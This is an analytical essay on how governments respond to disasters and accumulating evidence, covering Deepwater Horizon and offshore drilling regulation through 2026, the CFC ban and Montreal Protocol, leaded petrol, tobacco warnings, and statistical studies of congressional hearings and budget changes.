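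The spill's own contribution is clearer in the rest of the Act, which required new tankers to have double hulls and most single-hulled ones to stop carrying oil in American waters by 2015. Shipowners also had to prepare for a worst-case spill. The Environmental and Energy Study Institute's *1990 Oil Spill Bill* (1990) also lists an audit of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, wider presidential power to take over a clean-up, and drug and alcohol testing for some ship workers. The captain of the Exxon Valdez had been drinking ashore, although a jury acquitted him of operating the ship while drunk. One section, plainly aimed at the Exxon Valdez, bars from Prince William Sound any tanker that has spilled more than a million gallons since March 22, 1989, two days before the accident.

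The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 focused much less on oil wells than on tankers. It made the operator of an offshore well pay for the clean-up but capped its liability for other damage, such as lost fishing income, at $75 million, and the cap was still at that level in 2010. The cap does not apply if the operator was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule.

### What regulators knew before Deepwater Horizon

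On April 20, 2010, a crew on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was finishing BP's Macondo well, beneath 5,000 feet of water off Louisiana. The cement at the bottom of the well failed, the crew misread a pressure test, and gas reached the rig and exploded. Eleven workers died. More than four million barrels of oil escaped before BP capped the well 87 days later. The death toll and spill volume come from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama appointed to investigate.

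The last defence against such an accident is the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on top of the well. If everything else fails, its blind shear ram is meant to drive steel blades through the drill pipe and seal the well. Deepwater Horizon had one blind shear ram, and it did not seal the well.

The federal regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), had years of warnings about these devices. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Supplemental Information Regarding Federal Regulation of Deepwater Drilling* (2010) lists them. In July 2001, a consultants' study concluded that every deepwater rig should have two blind shear rams. A 2002 study painted a "grim picture" of the rams' chances of working in an emergency. Studies in 2003 and 2004 raised doubts about the backup controls and about whether some rigs' blades could cut their own pipe.

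MMS revised its drilling rules in 2003 and did not require a second ram. It asked companies to show in their permit applications that the one they had could cut the pipe. An MMS engineer who reviewed such applications in New Orleans later testified that nobody had told him to look for this. In the same revision, MMS dropped the idea of setting rules for cementing after the operators' association said it would oppose them.

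Democratic staff wrote the memo for a hearing with two Republican former secretaries of the interior, so they had a reason to emphasize the Bush years. But they also faulted Obama's Interior Department, which had approved BP's plans for Macondo without a thorough environmental review. The warnings are documented, but it is less certain that heeding them would have stopped the spill. Later forensic work suggested that the pipe had buckled to one side, where the blades could not cut it cleanly. It is unclear whether a second ram at a different height would have done better.

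Another warning came from Australia, where the Montara well in the Timor Sea blew out on August 21, 2009, and leaked for ten weeks. Nobody died, and the water was shallow, but the cement at the bottom of the well had failed, as it would at Macondo eight months later. The Australian inquiry reported to the government in June 2010, when Macondo was already leaking. Montara resembles the near miss at the Davis-Besse reactor before Three Mile Island, except that newspapers covered Montara at the time.

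MMS was badly placed to act on any of this. It leased the seabed, collected the revenue and enforced safety rules. The National Commission found that political and industry pressure pushed it to favour faster development over caution. MMS had 60 inspectors for almost 4,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. It had about as many inspectors in 1985, but the number of producing deepwater wells had since risen from 65 to 602. In 2008 the department's inspector general found that officials in an MMS royalty programme had taken gifts from oil company staff, used drugs with them and sometimes had affairs with them.

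Companies in the Gulf reported 79 losses of well control between 1996 and 2009, but they were not legally required to report near misses. MMS had proposed collecting more data on incidents, but it dropped the proposal when the White House budget office sided with the industry over the cost.

### What the executive did

According to the Department of the Interior's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report*, Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the break-up of the Minerals Management Service (MMS) on May 19, 2010, while the well was still leaking. By October 2011 the department had replaced it with one bureau for leasing, another for safety and a separate office for revenue.

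In late May the department also stopped deepwater drilling for six months, which idled 33 rigs. A federal judge blocked the moratorium on June 22, finding that the department had not justified halting every rig because of one accident. Salazar issued a revised version in July and lifted it in October, seven weeks early. The moratorium cost many rig workers their income, which made regulation less popular in Louisiana.

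That autumn the department required companies to run a documented safety-management system covering their own and their contractors' work. MMS had tried to impose this requirement under several administrations, but the industry had blocked it each time. Another rule required companies to get independent confirmation that their shear rams could cut the pipe.

A fuller rule on blowout preventers and well design did not come until April 2016. It gave companies until April 2021 to fit subsea blowout preventers with two sets of shearing blades, only one of which had to be able to seal the well. The consultants had recommended two sealing rams almost twenty years earlier.

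### What Congress did

Congress paid the spill plenty of attention. The House energy committee alone held seven hearings in the first three months and approved a blowout prevention bill 48 to 0. On July 30, 2010, the full House voted 209 to 193 for a broader bill that would have tightened safety rules and abolished the $75 million liability cap. The Senate never voted on its own version. It would not even give the commission power to compel witnesses, which the House had approved 420 to 1.

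The commission reported in January 2011. There is no agreed count of how many of its recommendations governments and companies have met, partly because many recommendations contain several demands. In April 2012 its former members gave the administration a B, the industry a C+ and Congress a D. The outcomes of seven of the main proposals suggest reasons for these grades.

| Recommendation | What happened |
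|---|---|
| Add outside audits to the new safety-management rule | Interior required them in 2013 |
| Create an independent safety agency by statute, with a director on a fixed term | Interior created a safety bureau by order; Congress passed no statute |
| Fund oversight from industry fees | Congress raised inspection fees from about $10 million to about $60 million a year |
| Spend most Clean Water Act penalties on restoring the Gulf | Congress agreed in 2012 |
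| Raise the liability cap significantly | Congress left it alone; Interior adjusted it for inflation |
| Protect offshore workers who report safety lapses | The House passed a bill in 2010; the Senate did not |
| Found an industry safety institute separate from the American Petroleum Institute | The American Petroleum Institute founded one inside itself |

The commission modelled its proposed institute partly on the self-policing body that nuclear operators set up after Three Mile Island. The oil industry accepted the idea but dropped the main safeguard the commission wanted, which was to keep the institute separate from any lobbying group.

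In 2012, Congress passed the RESTORE Act as part of a transport bill. *Senate Hearing 112-826* presents the proposal behind it as a way to restore the Gulf Coast. The Act sends 80 per cent of the civil penalties from the Deepwater Horizon spill to five Gulf states and to projects there. BP later agreed to pay $5.5 billion in such penalties, of which the Act's share is $4.4 billion. The money was useful, but none of it made wells safer. The Act fits the theory that relief takes priority over prevention, though the two were hardly competing for the same money here.

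In 2014, the Interior Department raised the liability cap to $134 million, the first adjustment since 1990. The increase only accounted for inflation, and the new cap was far below the tens of billions of dollars that the Deepwater Horizon spill cost BP.

### The rules and agencies in 2026

Most of the 2016 well control rule is still in force. The first Trump administration loosened parts of it in 2019, and environmental groups sued. *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*, from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, cites reports that the safety bureau had granted 1,700 waivers before the 2019 changes. The Biden administration tightened some provisions again in 2023.

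In February 2026 the bureau proposed to undo a few of those changes. Companies would have 120 days instead of 90 to begin investigating a failed blowout preventer, and they would no longer routinely submit the qualifications of their outside inspectors. The rollback would be very small. In the Federal Register (2026), the bureau estimates that it would save the whole industry $434,412 over ten years, or about $43,000 a year.

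The agencies have changed much more. On July 10, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order merging the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration. Democrats and environmentalists object that the merger reverses key reforms made after the Deepwater Horizon spill (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Senior Democrats had requested an inquiry into the reorganization two days before the order (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*).

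The Department of the Interior defended the merger in *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, arguing that the two bureaus duplicated each other's managers and computer systems, that the revenue office would stay separate, and that every safety regulation would remain in effect. It also asserted that reviews of the disaster had blamed companies' operational failures, not the organisation of MMS. The commission did trace the immediate causes to mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean, but it also found that mixing MMS's duties had weakened the agency. It thought even Salazar's split did too little to protect safety officials from pressure to produce oil, and the merger now puts those officials under the same director as the staff who sell the leases.

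The new agency's acting director stayed less than two months after the order. Patteson (2026), in *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*, reported in August that he was leaving for Halliburton, which had cemented the Macondo well. The same month, Interior proposed easing safety requirements for Arctic drilling, its second attempt to do so, according to Anchondo (2026) in *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*.

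Federal auditors reported in GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* (November 2026) that the regulations on companies' spill response plans had not changed since 1997. The safety bureau began trying to update them soon after its creation in 2011, but as of May 2026, a proposal to add the lessons of Deepwater Horizon was stalled inside the department. The bureau had also met its yearly target for the most valuable unannounced spill exercises in only one of seven years.

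### Why the larger spill produced less legislation

Congress had a bill ready in 1989 and not in 2010, but that probably does not explain the different outcomes. The commission found that nobody in Congress had introduced a bill on the risks of deepwater drilling before the explosion, yet the House wrote and passed one within 101 days. After Exxon Valdez, the Senate took 133 days to pass its bill and the House took 230. Raising the liability cap needed hardly any drafting, since it meant changing one number.

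Congress had bargained over oil spill legislation for fourteen years by 1990, the year after the Exxon Valdez spill, so only four major issues remained when the two chambers met to merge their bills. It had no comparable groundwork in 2010, after Deepwater Horizon. The Interior Department, however, had been trying to issue its safety-management rule for years, and having a prepared text helped it adopt the rule within six months of the explosion.

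Party division explains more of the difference between the two outcomes. In 1990 a Democratic Congress and a Republican president agreed on the law. In 2010 Democrats controlled both chambers and the White House, but the House vote split largely along party lines, and Senate Democrats did not have the 60 votes they needed to overcome a filibuster. Democrats also had less time, because if Congress had again taken seventeen months, the final vote would have come in September 2011, eight months after Republicans took control of the House. *Oil spill panel calls for sweeping changes* (Los Angeles Times, 2011) described "anti-regulatory fervor" in the House when the commission reported.

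Bob Graham, the commission's co-chairman and a former Democratic senator, expected the new Congress to make an exception. In ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*, he argued that drilling rules were different because the government owned the seabed. He was wrong about the liability cap, but the same divided Congress passed the RESTORE Act, which the Senate backed by 76 votes to 22 in March 2012. Republicans from the Gulf would vote for an oil spill law that brought money to their states, but not for one that raised the cost of drilling.

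Some Democrats from oil states also opposed raising the liability cap, so industry opposition should be considered separately from party. In 1989 the oil companies had wanted a federal law because they hoped it would override state laws. In 2010 they had nothing to gain from a new law. Smaller drillers argued that insurers would drop them if the cap rose, and the commission agreed that this concern had some merit. It suggested phasing in the increase or letting companies insure one another, but Congress did neither. Industry opposition had also delayed the safety-management rule for years, but a single department could issue that rule on its own and did so in 2010, whereas a bill could be blocked by 41 senators.

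Congress probably also felt less pressure to act because Interior already had broad legal powers over offshore wells and could issue safety rules without a new statute. In 1989, by contrast, no agency could have rewritten liability law. Interior's powers explain fairly well why Congress passed no safety statute after Deepwater Horizon, though the 2026 merger shows the drawback of relying on orders. They can't explain why Congress didn't raise the liability cap, because only Congress could raise it by more than inflation.

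BP may have done the most to save the liability cap by waiving it and setting aside $20 billion for claims. By December 11, 2010, the claims office had paid more than $2.4 billion to over 164,000 people and businesses. Exxon, by contrast, fought its punitive damages in court until 2008. The commission warned that a smaller company might have gone bankrupt long before it paid for the damage. If such a company had drilled the Macondo well, senators would have faced thousands of unpaid fishermen and hotel owners, many of them in Republican states, and the cap would have been much harder to defend.

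## Ozone, leaded petrol and smoking: policy from accumulating evidence

In 1978 the United States banned most spray cans that used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), because two chemists had calculated that these gases might thin the ozone layer. There had been no disaster, and nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. A government can therefore restrict a hazard based on research alone. The later history of CFCs, and the histories of leaded petrol and cigarettes, help explain why restrictions often take much longer.

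### The spray-can ban

Chemists invented CFCs in the 1930s. The gases do not burn, corrode metal or poison people, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, pointed out that this stability also lets CFCs survive the rain and chemical reactions that remove most gases from the lower atmosphere. CFCs slowly drift up to the stratosphere, where strong sunlight breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. Two other scientists had worked out a year earlier that chlorine there would destroy ozone in a chain reaction lasting decades. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

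Congress held hearings before the end of the year. A task force from thirteen federal agencies then spent four months reviewing the research, according to *Synthetics, Latent Risks and Governmental Response*, and recommended regulation. Alexander Schmidt, the head of the Food and Drug Administration, called the matter "a simple case of negligible benefit measured against possible catastrophic risk" (quoted in Morris, 2021, *How the Montreal Protocol Applied the Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*).

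The benefit was negligible because spray cans were easy to replace. *Ozone and climate governance* (Grundmann, 2018) lists roll-on deodorants, pump sprays and cans that used butane, all of which companies already knew how to make. Many shoppers had switched before the ban. The law also required little proof. The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the ozone layer and endanger public health.

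In *The Battle of Montreal*, Militello (2019) says that American CFC production then fell by 95 per cent. That can only be true of production for spray cans, because American factories went on making CFCs for refrigerators and air conditioners. Still, the United States had produced so much that its ban levelled off world emissions for several years.

Canada and a few Nordic countries passed similar bans, but the European Community, which exported about 40 per cent of the CFCs it made, did not. In 1982 the American National Academy of Sciences suggested that the threat was smaller than scientists had thought, and some members of Congress used its report to argue against further rules. In the threshold model, the ban and the milder estimate both lowered the pressure to act before anyone had dealt with the CFCs in refrigerators.

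### Did the ozone hole produce the treaty?

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on ozone research but set no limits on CFCs. They also planned further talks, aiming for a binding protocol in 1987. Two months later, three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1960s. Rowland called this the "ozone hole". In September 1987 about two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by 1998 and freeze their use of halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers.

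Many people conclude from this sequence that the ozone hole caused the treaty. Jehn (2026) calls the hole a "dramatic, focussing event" that created urgency, and the newsletter The Option Space calls it a warning shot that worked because institutions and substitutes were ready.

The American negotiators disagreed about whether the ozone hole influenced the Montreal Protocol. Their leader, Benedick, told the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that during the talks most scientists considered the hole an anomaly that did not fit their models and might have had a natural cause. He described the treaty as preventive, not as a response to any event. His deputy at Montreal, Robert Reinstein, remembered the hole as "one of the big events affecting the negotiations" in an oral history published by ADST, which interviews retired diplomats. Militello calls the hole's effect on the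 talks negligible but gives little evidence for this.

Benedick is right about the science. Eighteen researchers went to Antarctica in August 1986 to look for the cause of the ozone hole, and they reported only that chlorine from man-made chemicals "probably" played an important role. A larger expedition was still flying aircraft through the hole while diplomats were finishing the treaty, and its first results came out about two weeks after the signing.

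The official American case for a treaty did not depend on the ozone hole either. In late 1986 the EPA predicted 40 million extra cases of skin cancer if CFC emissions kept growing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Decision Near on Curbs Against Ozone Depletion*. A May 1987 White House paper (Reagan Library, 1987) concluded from the EPA's work that "the costs of inaction are potentially enormous". The models of the time had not predicted the hole, so the calculation would have been much the same without it.

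But officials can fear something they cannot yet explain. At Vienna the United States and its allies had mainly asked other countries to copy the spray-can ban. By November 1986 the American government wanted to cut nearly all CFC production. Possible reasons for the change include the ozone hole and a three-volume 1986 assessment by about 150 scientists from several countries. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, gives most of the credit to a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials who won over both the American government and DuPont, the largest CFC producer.

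Public alarm is a weaker explanation. ADST's *From Domestic Pains to Global Gains*, about another American official at the talks, says fears of skin cancer spread quickly after the discovery. But in a poll taken a few months after the signing, Americans ranked ozone depletion fourteenth among 28 environmental problems, and fewer than half were seriously concerned about it. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, which cites the poll, also notes that newspapers ran few stories about ozone between 1977 and 1985, though that count stops too early to show how the press reacted to the hole.

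The ozone hole did not start the negotiations, but it probably made the 1987 limits stricter. Its effect was clearer afterwards. In March 1988 an international panel blamed CFCs and halons for the hole and reported small losses of ozone over North America, Europe and Asia. The hole was therefore strong evidence about CFCs, as well as a frightening picture, when governments agreed two years later to phase them out completely.

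The discovery of the ozone hole consisted of measurements of losses that had been growing since about 1979, so it was not much like a reactor accident or an oil spill. Benedick adds that American and Japanese satellites had not revealed the losses because their software rejected such low readings as errors. Scientists turned several years of data into news by publishing them under a memorable name.

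### Substitutes and the cost of waiting

CFCs were much harder to replace in refrigerators than in spray cans. DuPont, which made a quarter of the world's supply, identified a possible replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. Dialogue Earth therefore argues that technology made the treaty possible. Benedick thinks the treaty did more to create the technology, because companies could not yet meet its targets in 1987. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair in Washington for CFC substitutes.

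Both accounts are plausible. Turning a patented process into a working factory takes a lot of work, and nobody had much reason to do it while customers could still buy cheaper CFCs. Dialogue Earth itself quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin, who called this a chicken-and-egg problem because companies would not develop substitutes without regulation, and many people would not support regulation without the promise of substitutes.

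DuPont and its American competitors also had commercial reasons to want a treaty. They had already lost the spray-can market at home, while European producers had kept theirs. In September 1986 an alliance of about 500 American companies that made or used CFCs accepted international controls. Reinstein recalled that Britain's main producer, ICI, did not yet have substitutes, so the talks became partly a trade dispute. Five companies dominated world production, which made a deal easier. According to GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, the market leaders also expected regulation to protect them from new competitors in countries such as India and China. The treaty banned trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so no country could profit by refusing to sign.

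Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's paper and the protocol. Chlorine over Antarctica had risen from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 with no visible effect on ozone, but above that level the ozone collapsed each spring. By 1988 the concentration had reached 3 parts per billion and was still rising, and some CFCs last for more than a century. Waiting for measurable damage therefore meant acting too late to prevent the hole. Governments still avoided far worse damage by agreeing to the protocol. National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) cites an EPA estimate that the treaty will prevent 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer in the United States.

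### Lead in petrol and lead in blood

The disaster involving leaded petrol happened sixty years before the main American rule on it. Refiners began adding lead in the 1920s because it was a cheap way to stop engines knocking. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died of lead poisoning from making the additive. The manufacturer suspended sales, but a government committee found no good reason to ban the product, and sales resumed in 1926.

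In 1973 the EPA began to reduce the amount of lead in petrol. Since lead ruins catalytic converters, which clean a car's exhaust, filling stations also had to sell unleaded petrol for newer cars. By 1982 the limit was 1.10 grams per gallon of leaded petrol. In March 1985 the agency announced that the limit would fall to 0.50 grams that July and to 0.10 grams in January 1986, which it called a 90 per cent cut (EPA, 1985).

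The best new evidence came from a national health survey that measured lead in Americans' blood between 1976 and 1980. Average levels fell by more than a third while refiners cut their use of lead. The decline alone was weak evidence that petrol was responsible, because people were also taking in less lead from other sources, such as the solder in food cans. But blood lead also rose each summer, when Americans drove more, and canned food does not contain more lead in summer. In separate experiments, researchers put lead with an unusual mix of isotopes into petrol and then found it in people's blood. Petrol supplied about half of the lead in Americans' blood during the 1970s.

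In *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, written for the EPA, Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985) used these results to compare the costs and benefits of the new limit. To estimate the cost, they ran a computer model of the refining industry under the old and new limits and took the difference. They estimated that the rule would keep 172,000 children in 1986 below 25 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, the level at which federal health officials recommended medical follow-up. Each child above that level cost about $900 in medical care and $2,600 in extra teaching, so the estimated benefit to children was about $600 million.

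| Estimated effect in 1986 | $ million, 1983 prices |
|---|---|
| Extra refining cost | −608 |
| Lower car maintenance costs | +914 |
| Better fuel economy | +187 |
| Medical care and extra teaching for children | +600 |
| Less damage from other exhaust pollutants | +222 |
| Net benefit | about +1,315 |
| Lower blood pressure in men, not used in the decision | +5,897 |

Lead corrodes exhaust systems and spark plugs, so the savings on car maintenance alone exceeded the cost of the rule. Someone who doubted every study of children's health could still have supported the cut in lead. Drivers had little reason to demand it, since the saving was only about $17 a year for a typical car and leaded petrol was cheaper at the pump.

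The rule's largest and least certain benefit was lower blood pressure. Two recent studies had linked lead to high blood pressure, and the analysis implied that the rule would prevent about 5,000 deaths in 1986 among white men aged 40 to 59. The EPA left this benefit out of its decision because other scientists had not had time to review the studies, but the rule was worth adopting without it.

On these figures, postponing the limit by one year from 1986 would have cost the country about $1.3 billion, or $7.2 billion if the blood-pressure studies were right, and left 172,000 more children above the danger level. Delay in earlier years probably cost more, because Americans were burning more leaded petrol. The estimate is low in one respect, because it puts no monetary value on lasting damage to children's intelligence.

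Industry did cause delay. The campaign group EDF (2011), which opposed the lead producers, says that the producers attacked the health studies and tried to reverse the reductions in 1978, 1982 and 1985. By 1985, however, the government had its own reason to analyse the reductions, because President Reagan had ordered agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of any rule costing more than $100 million a year. Environmentalists feared that such analysis would weaken regulation, but in this case it supported a much stricter rule. EPA later reviewed 15 of its analyses, which had cost about $10 million altogether, and credited the one on lead with raising net benefits by $6.7 billion.

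### Cigarettes and the demand for proof

Doctors had much stronger evidence against cigarettes than chemists had against CFCs in 1974. In 1950 Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, published large comparisons of lung cancer patients with other patients. Doll and Hill's study included 649 men with lung cancer and 649 without it. Only 2 of the men with cancer had never smoked, compared with 27 of the others. The odds of being a smoker were therefore about 14 times as high among the men with cancer, although this estimate is very rough because so few of them were non-smokers.

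Sick men might misremember how much they had smoked. So in 1951 Doll and Hill asked some 40,000 British doctors about their smoking, and then recorded who died. By 1956, deaths from lung cancer were clearly more common among the doctors who smoked more.

In January 1954 American tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to pay for research and stated that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer. The most convincing proof would have been an experiment that made randomly chosen people smoke for decades, which would have been unethical. The companies could therefore dismiss each new study as mere statistics and call for another, and their funding of research made them look responsible as they did so. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product"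 in a memo describing the strategy.

The US Surgeon General, the federal government's chief public health doctor, appointed a committee of ten scientists in 1962 and let the tobacco industry veto candidates, which made it hard for the companies to call the committee biased. Its members reviewed thousands of articles and concluded in January 1964 that cigarettes cause lung cancer in men. The Surgeon General released the report on a Saturday, partly to get it into the Sunday newspapers. Specialists already knew most of what was in it, but the public heard fourteen years of research as a single piece of news.

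The first restrictions were weak. The Federal Trade Commission planned to require warnings on packets and in advertisements, but in 1965 Congress passed a law that required only a mild warning on packets, starting in 1966, and barred the commission for several years from requiring one in advertisements. At the 1965 hearings, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote this testimony in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* as an example of a tactic that industries also used over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They fear the same tactic could now delay AI regulation. Cigarette advertisements stayed on American television and radio until January 1971.

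An industry that demands more evidence may want an answer rather than a delay. Benedick recalled that in 1985 the British government, which opposed controls on CFCs, stopped paying for the Antarctic research that had revealed the ozone hole. The American chemical industry's trade association paid for it instead. Its members hoped the results would make controls unnecessary, but they wanted to know either way, and in 1986 they accepted controls. The tobacco companies, by contrast, were still disputing the link between smoking and cancer decades after 1964.

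The harm caused by that delay is hard to quantify. Americans smoked about 3,500 cigarettes per adult in 1950 and more than 4,300 in 1963, so smoking was still increasing while the companies asked for proof. Theodore Holford and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the campaign against smoking had prevented about 8 million early deaths in the United States since 1964. That averages 160,000 a year, but multiplying this average by the years of delay would not give a reliable estimate, because lung cancer takes decades to develop and the benefits were small at first.

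### Why the best evidence brought the weakest rules

The substitute products that companies could sell seem to have mattered more than the strength of the evidence, which does not explain how quickly or strictly the American government acted in these cases.

| Hazard | Evidence published | Rule | Gap in years | What companies could sell instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs in spray cans | 1974 | US ban, 1978 | 4 | Pumps, roll-ons and other gases |
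| CFCs in other products | 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 | New chemicals, still in development |
| Lead in petrol | 1983, for the national blood survey | US cut of 90 per cent, announced 1985 | 2 | Unleaded petrol, already on sale |
| Cigarettes | 1950 | US warning on packets, in force 1966 | 16 | No safe cigarette |

The gaps are only a rough guide, because they depend on which study and which rule one chooses. Counting from the deaths of 1924, for example, leaded petrol took far longer than cigarettes. But the pattern makes sense, because refiners could still sell petrol without lead and DuPont could expect to sell its customers substitutes for CFCs. Tobacco companies lost the customers who took the warnings seriously.

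All three hazards also had something officials could count. Blood tests showed how much lead people had absorbed, and death certificates recorded lung cancer. For CFCs, officials knew how much companies were producing, and scientists could estimate the effect on ozone long before they could measure it. The 1977 law therefore mattered, because under a law that required proof of damage, the EPA would have had to wait until 1988.

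In each case, someone had an official duty to examine the evidence, but their powers differed. The EPA could issue a rule after its review, while the Surgeon General's committee could only advise. That left the decision on smoking to Congress, where tobacco-growing states had powerful representatives. A required review also prevents an inconvenient study from being set aside, as NASA's 1992 plan for an asteroid survey was.

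### The evidence that nobody acted on

These three hazards are famous because governments eventually dealt with them, so they are a misleading sample of how governments respond to slowly accumulating evidence. Famous reforms that followed disasters are misleading in the same way. If an agency ignores a sound study of a dangerous solvent, there may be no hearing or rule, and no reason for anyone to write about the case. The workers' illnesses may never appear in any statistics.

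Well-known failures are a biased sample too. In 1898 a British factory inspector described the harm done by asbestos dust, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. We know about her report largely because the hazard later became undeniable. Officials rightly ignored other warnings that were wrong. To find out how often governments act on good evidence, a researcher would need a list of warnings drawn up before anyone knew which were correct.

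Comparing governments that had the same evidence avoids part of this problem. In the 1970s, British and French officials could read the same papers on CFCs as American officials, but they had large export industries to protect and did not ban CFC spray cans. The American blood-lead results were available to every government from 1983, but Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, did not stop until 2021.

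## Statistical studies of hearings, countries and cities

Case histories of reactors, tankers and spray cans can explain how a reform happened, but not how often disasters lead to one. To estimate that, researchers have used data on witnesses at hearings, changes in budgets, governments' reports on their own progress, and votes. Their results suggest that disasters clearly affect what legislators talk about but have a much weaker effect on what governments do to prevent the next disaster.

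### Witnesses before Congress

In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland compared congressional testimony on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He coded what witnesses talked about and whether they supported or criticised existing policy. He separated testimony about a particular disaster, which he called event-centred, from testimony about the hazard in general.

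Event-centred testimony made up 39 per cent of the total for oil spills and 17 per cent for nuclear power, so testimony on oil pollution was much more likely to be a reaction to a particular accident. The lower figure does not mean that nuclear accidents had less effect, because Congress also hears testimony on reactors every year when it considers licensing, waste and research money. If 400 witnesses discussed nuclear power and 100 discussed oil pollution, for example, these percentages would amount to 68 witnesses talking about a nuclear accident and 39 talking about a spill.

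Most disasters also bring more negative attention from the press and policymakers, according to DeLeo and colleagues. This fits Baumgartner and Jones's account of how a policy community loses control of its subject, since people who are satisfied with a policy rarely ask for a hearing on it.

Earthquakes and hurricanes both repeatedly destroy American homes, but their politics have been very different. Birkland (2005) summarised what witnesses mainly discussed at hearings in his lecture slides, *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*. Witnesses who spoke about a particular earthquake mainly discussed disaster relief, while those who spoke about earthquakes in general mainly discussed the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, which Congress created in 1977 to reduce future damage. Hurricane witnesses mainly discussed relief, whether they spoke about a particular hurricane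 or hurricanes in general.

Birkland's main explanation is that earthquakes had an organised group of specialists and hurricanes did not. Scientists founded the Seismological Society of America in 1906, the year of the San Francisco earthquake. Structural engineers later joined them, bringing some knowledge of buildings from research on nuclear blasts. By the mid-1970s the group had powerful allies, including Frank Press, who became President Carter's science adviser, and Senator Alan Cranston of California. The specialists and their allies kept earthquakes on the agenda between disasters. The much smaller group of hurricane specialists did not get a comparable federal programme for wind damage until 2004, 27 years after the earthquake programme.

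Birkland lists other differences that could explain the gap. Forecasters can warn people about a hurricane, so evacuation is an alternative to stronger buildings. Large earthquakes have repeatedly hit one state, California, while hurricanes are scattered along a long coast. Engineers can make buildings safer in an earthquake, but reducing hurricane damage often means stopping people from building near the sea, which is unpopular. With only two hazards to compare, nobody can tell how much each difference matters.

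A large enough hurricane can change policy even without a strong group of specialists. Hurricane Andrew, which hit Florida in 1992, exposed shoddy construction and poor enforcement of building codes. Florida then changed the building code for the south of the state and set up a catastrophe fund. In 1999 it added a programme that spends $10 million a year, mostly on reducing future losses.

The slides also pair more than a dozen earthquake laws and programmes with the earthquakes that supposedly triggered them. Some pairs are convincing. California passed the Field Act, which set standards for school buildings, a month after the 1933 Long Beach earthquake wrecked schools there. Others are much looser. Birkland attributes a 1975 law creating a state safety commission to a 1971 earthquake, and two 1986 California laws to the 1985 Mexico City earthquake. If foreign earthquakes count and a law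 can follow four years later, almost any earthquake law can be matched to an earthquake.

Testimony is also a limited measure of attention. Committee chairs choose most of the witnesses, so it partly reflects what the majority party wants to hear. At a hearing that the committee would have held anyway, a witness may mention a recent disaster only because it makes a good opening. Counting witnesses misses private lobbying and most of what regulators do, including the rules that followed Three Mile Island. Hearings also don't commit anyone to act, as the many hearings after the Deepwater Horizon disaster showed.

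### Why budgets jump

*A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) examines yearly changes in public spending in several Western democracies. Most changes were close to zero, and a few were enormous. This pattern appeared in both presidential and parliamentary systems and in both national and local budgets, though local budgets were less prone to extreme changes.

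A hypothetical budget shows how far this pattern is from a bell curve. Suppose that in 95 per cent of years, spending on a programme changes by an amount drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and that in the other 5 per cent the standard deviation is 20 points. The standard deviation over all years is then about 4.9 points.

| Size of yearly change | Invented budget | Single bell curve |
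|---|---|---|
| Within one standard deviation of zero | 95 per cent of years | 68 per cent of years |
| More than four standard deviations from zero | 1 year in 60 | 1 year in 16,000 |

Jones and Baumgartner's threshold model, in which unanswered signals build up until the government responds, produces the same shape. Jones and colleagues also found that differences among countries matched differences in their formal institutions. This supports the idea of friction, because institutions determine how many people can block a decision.

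But the shape alone cannot confirm the model. The invented budget produces it from two kinds of year that occur at random, without any threshold, backlog or inattention. A researcher who combines a stable pension programme with a volatile farm subsidy programme could find much the same pattern.

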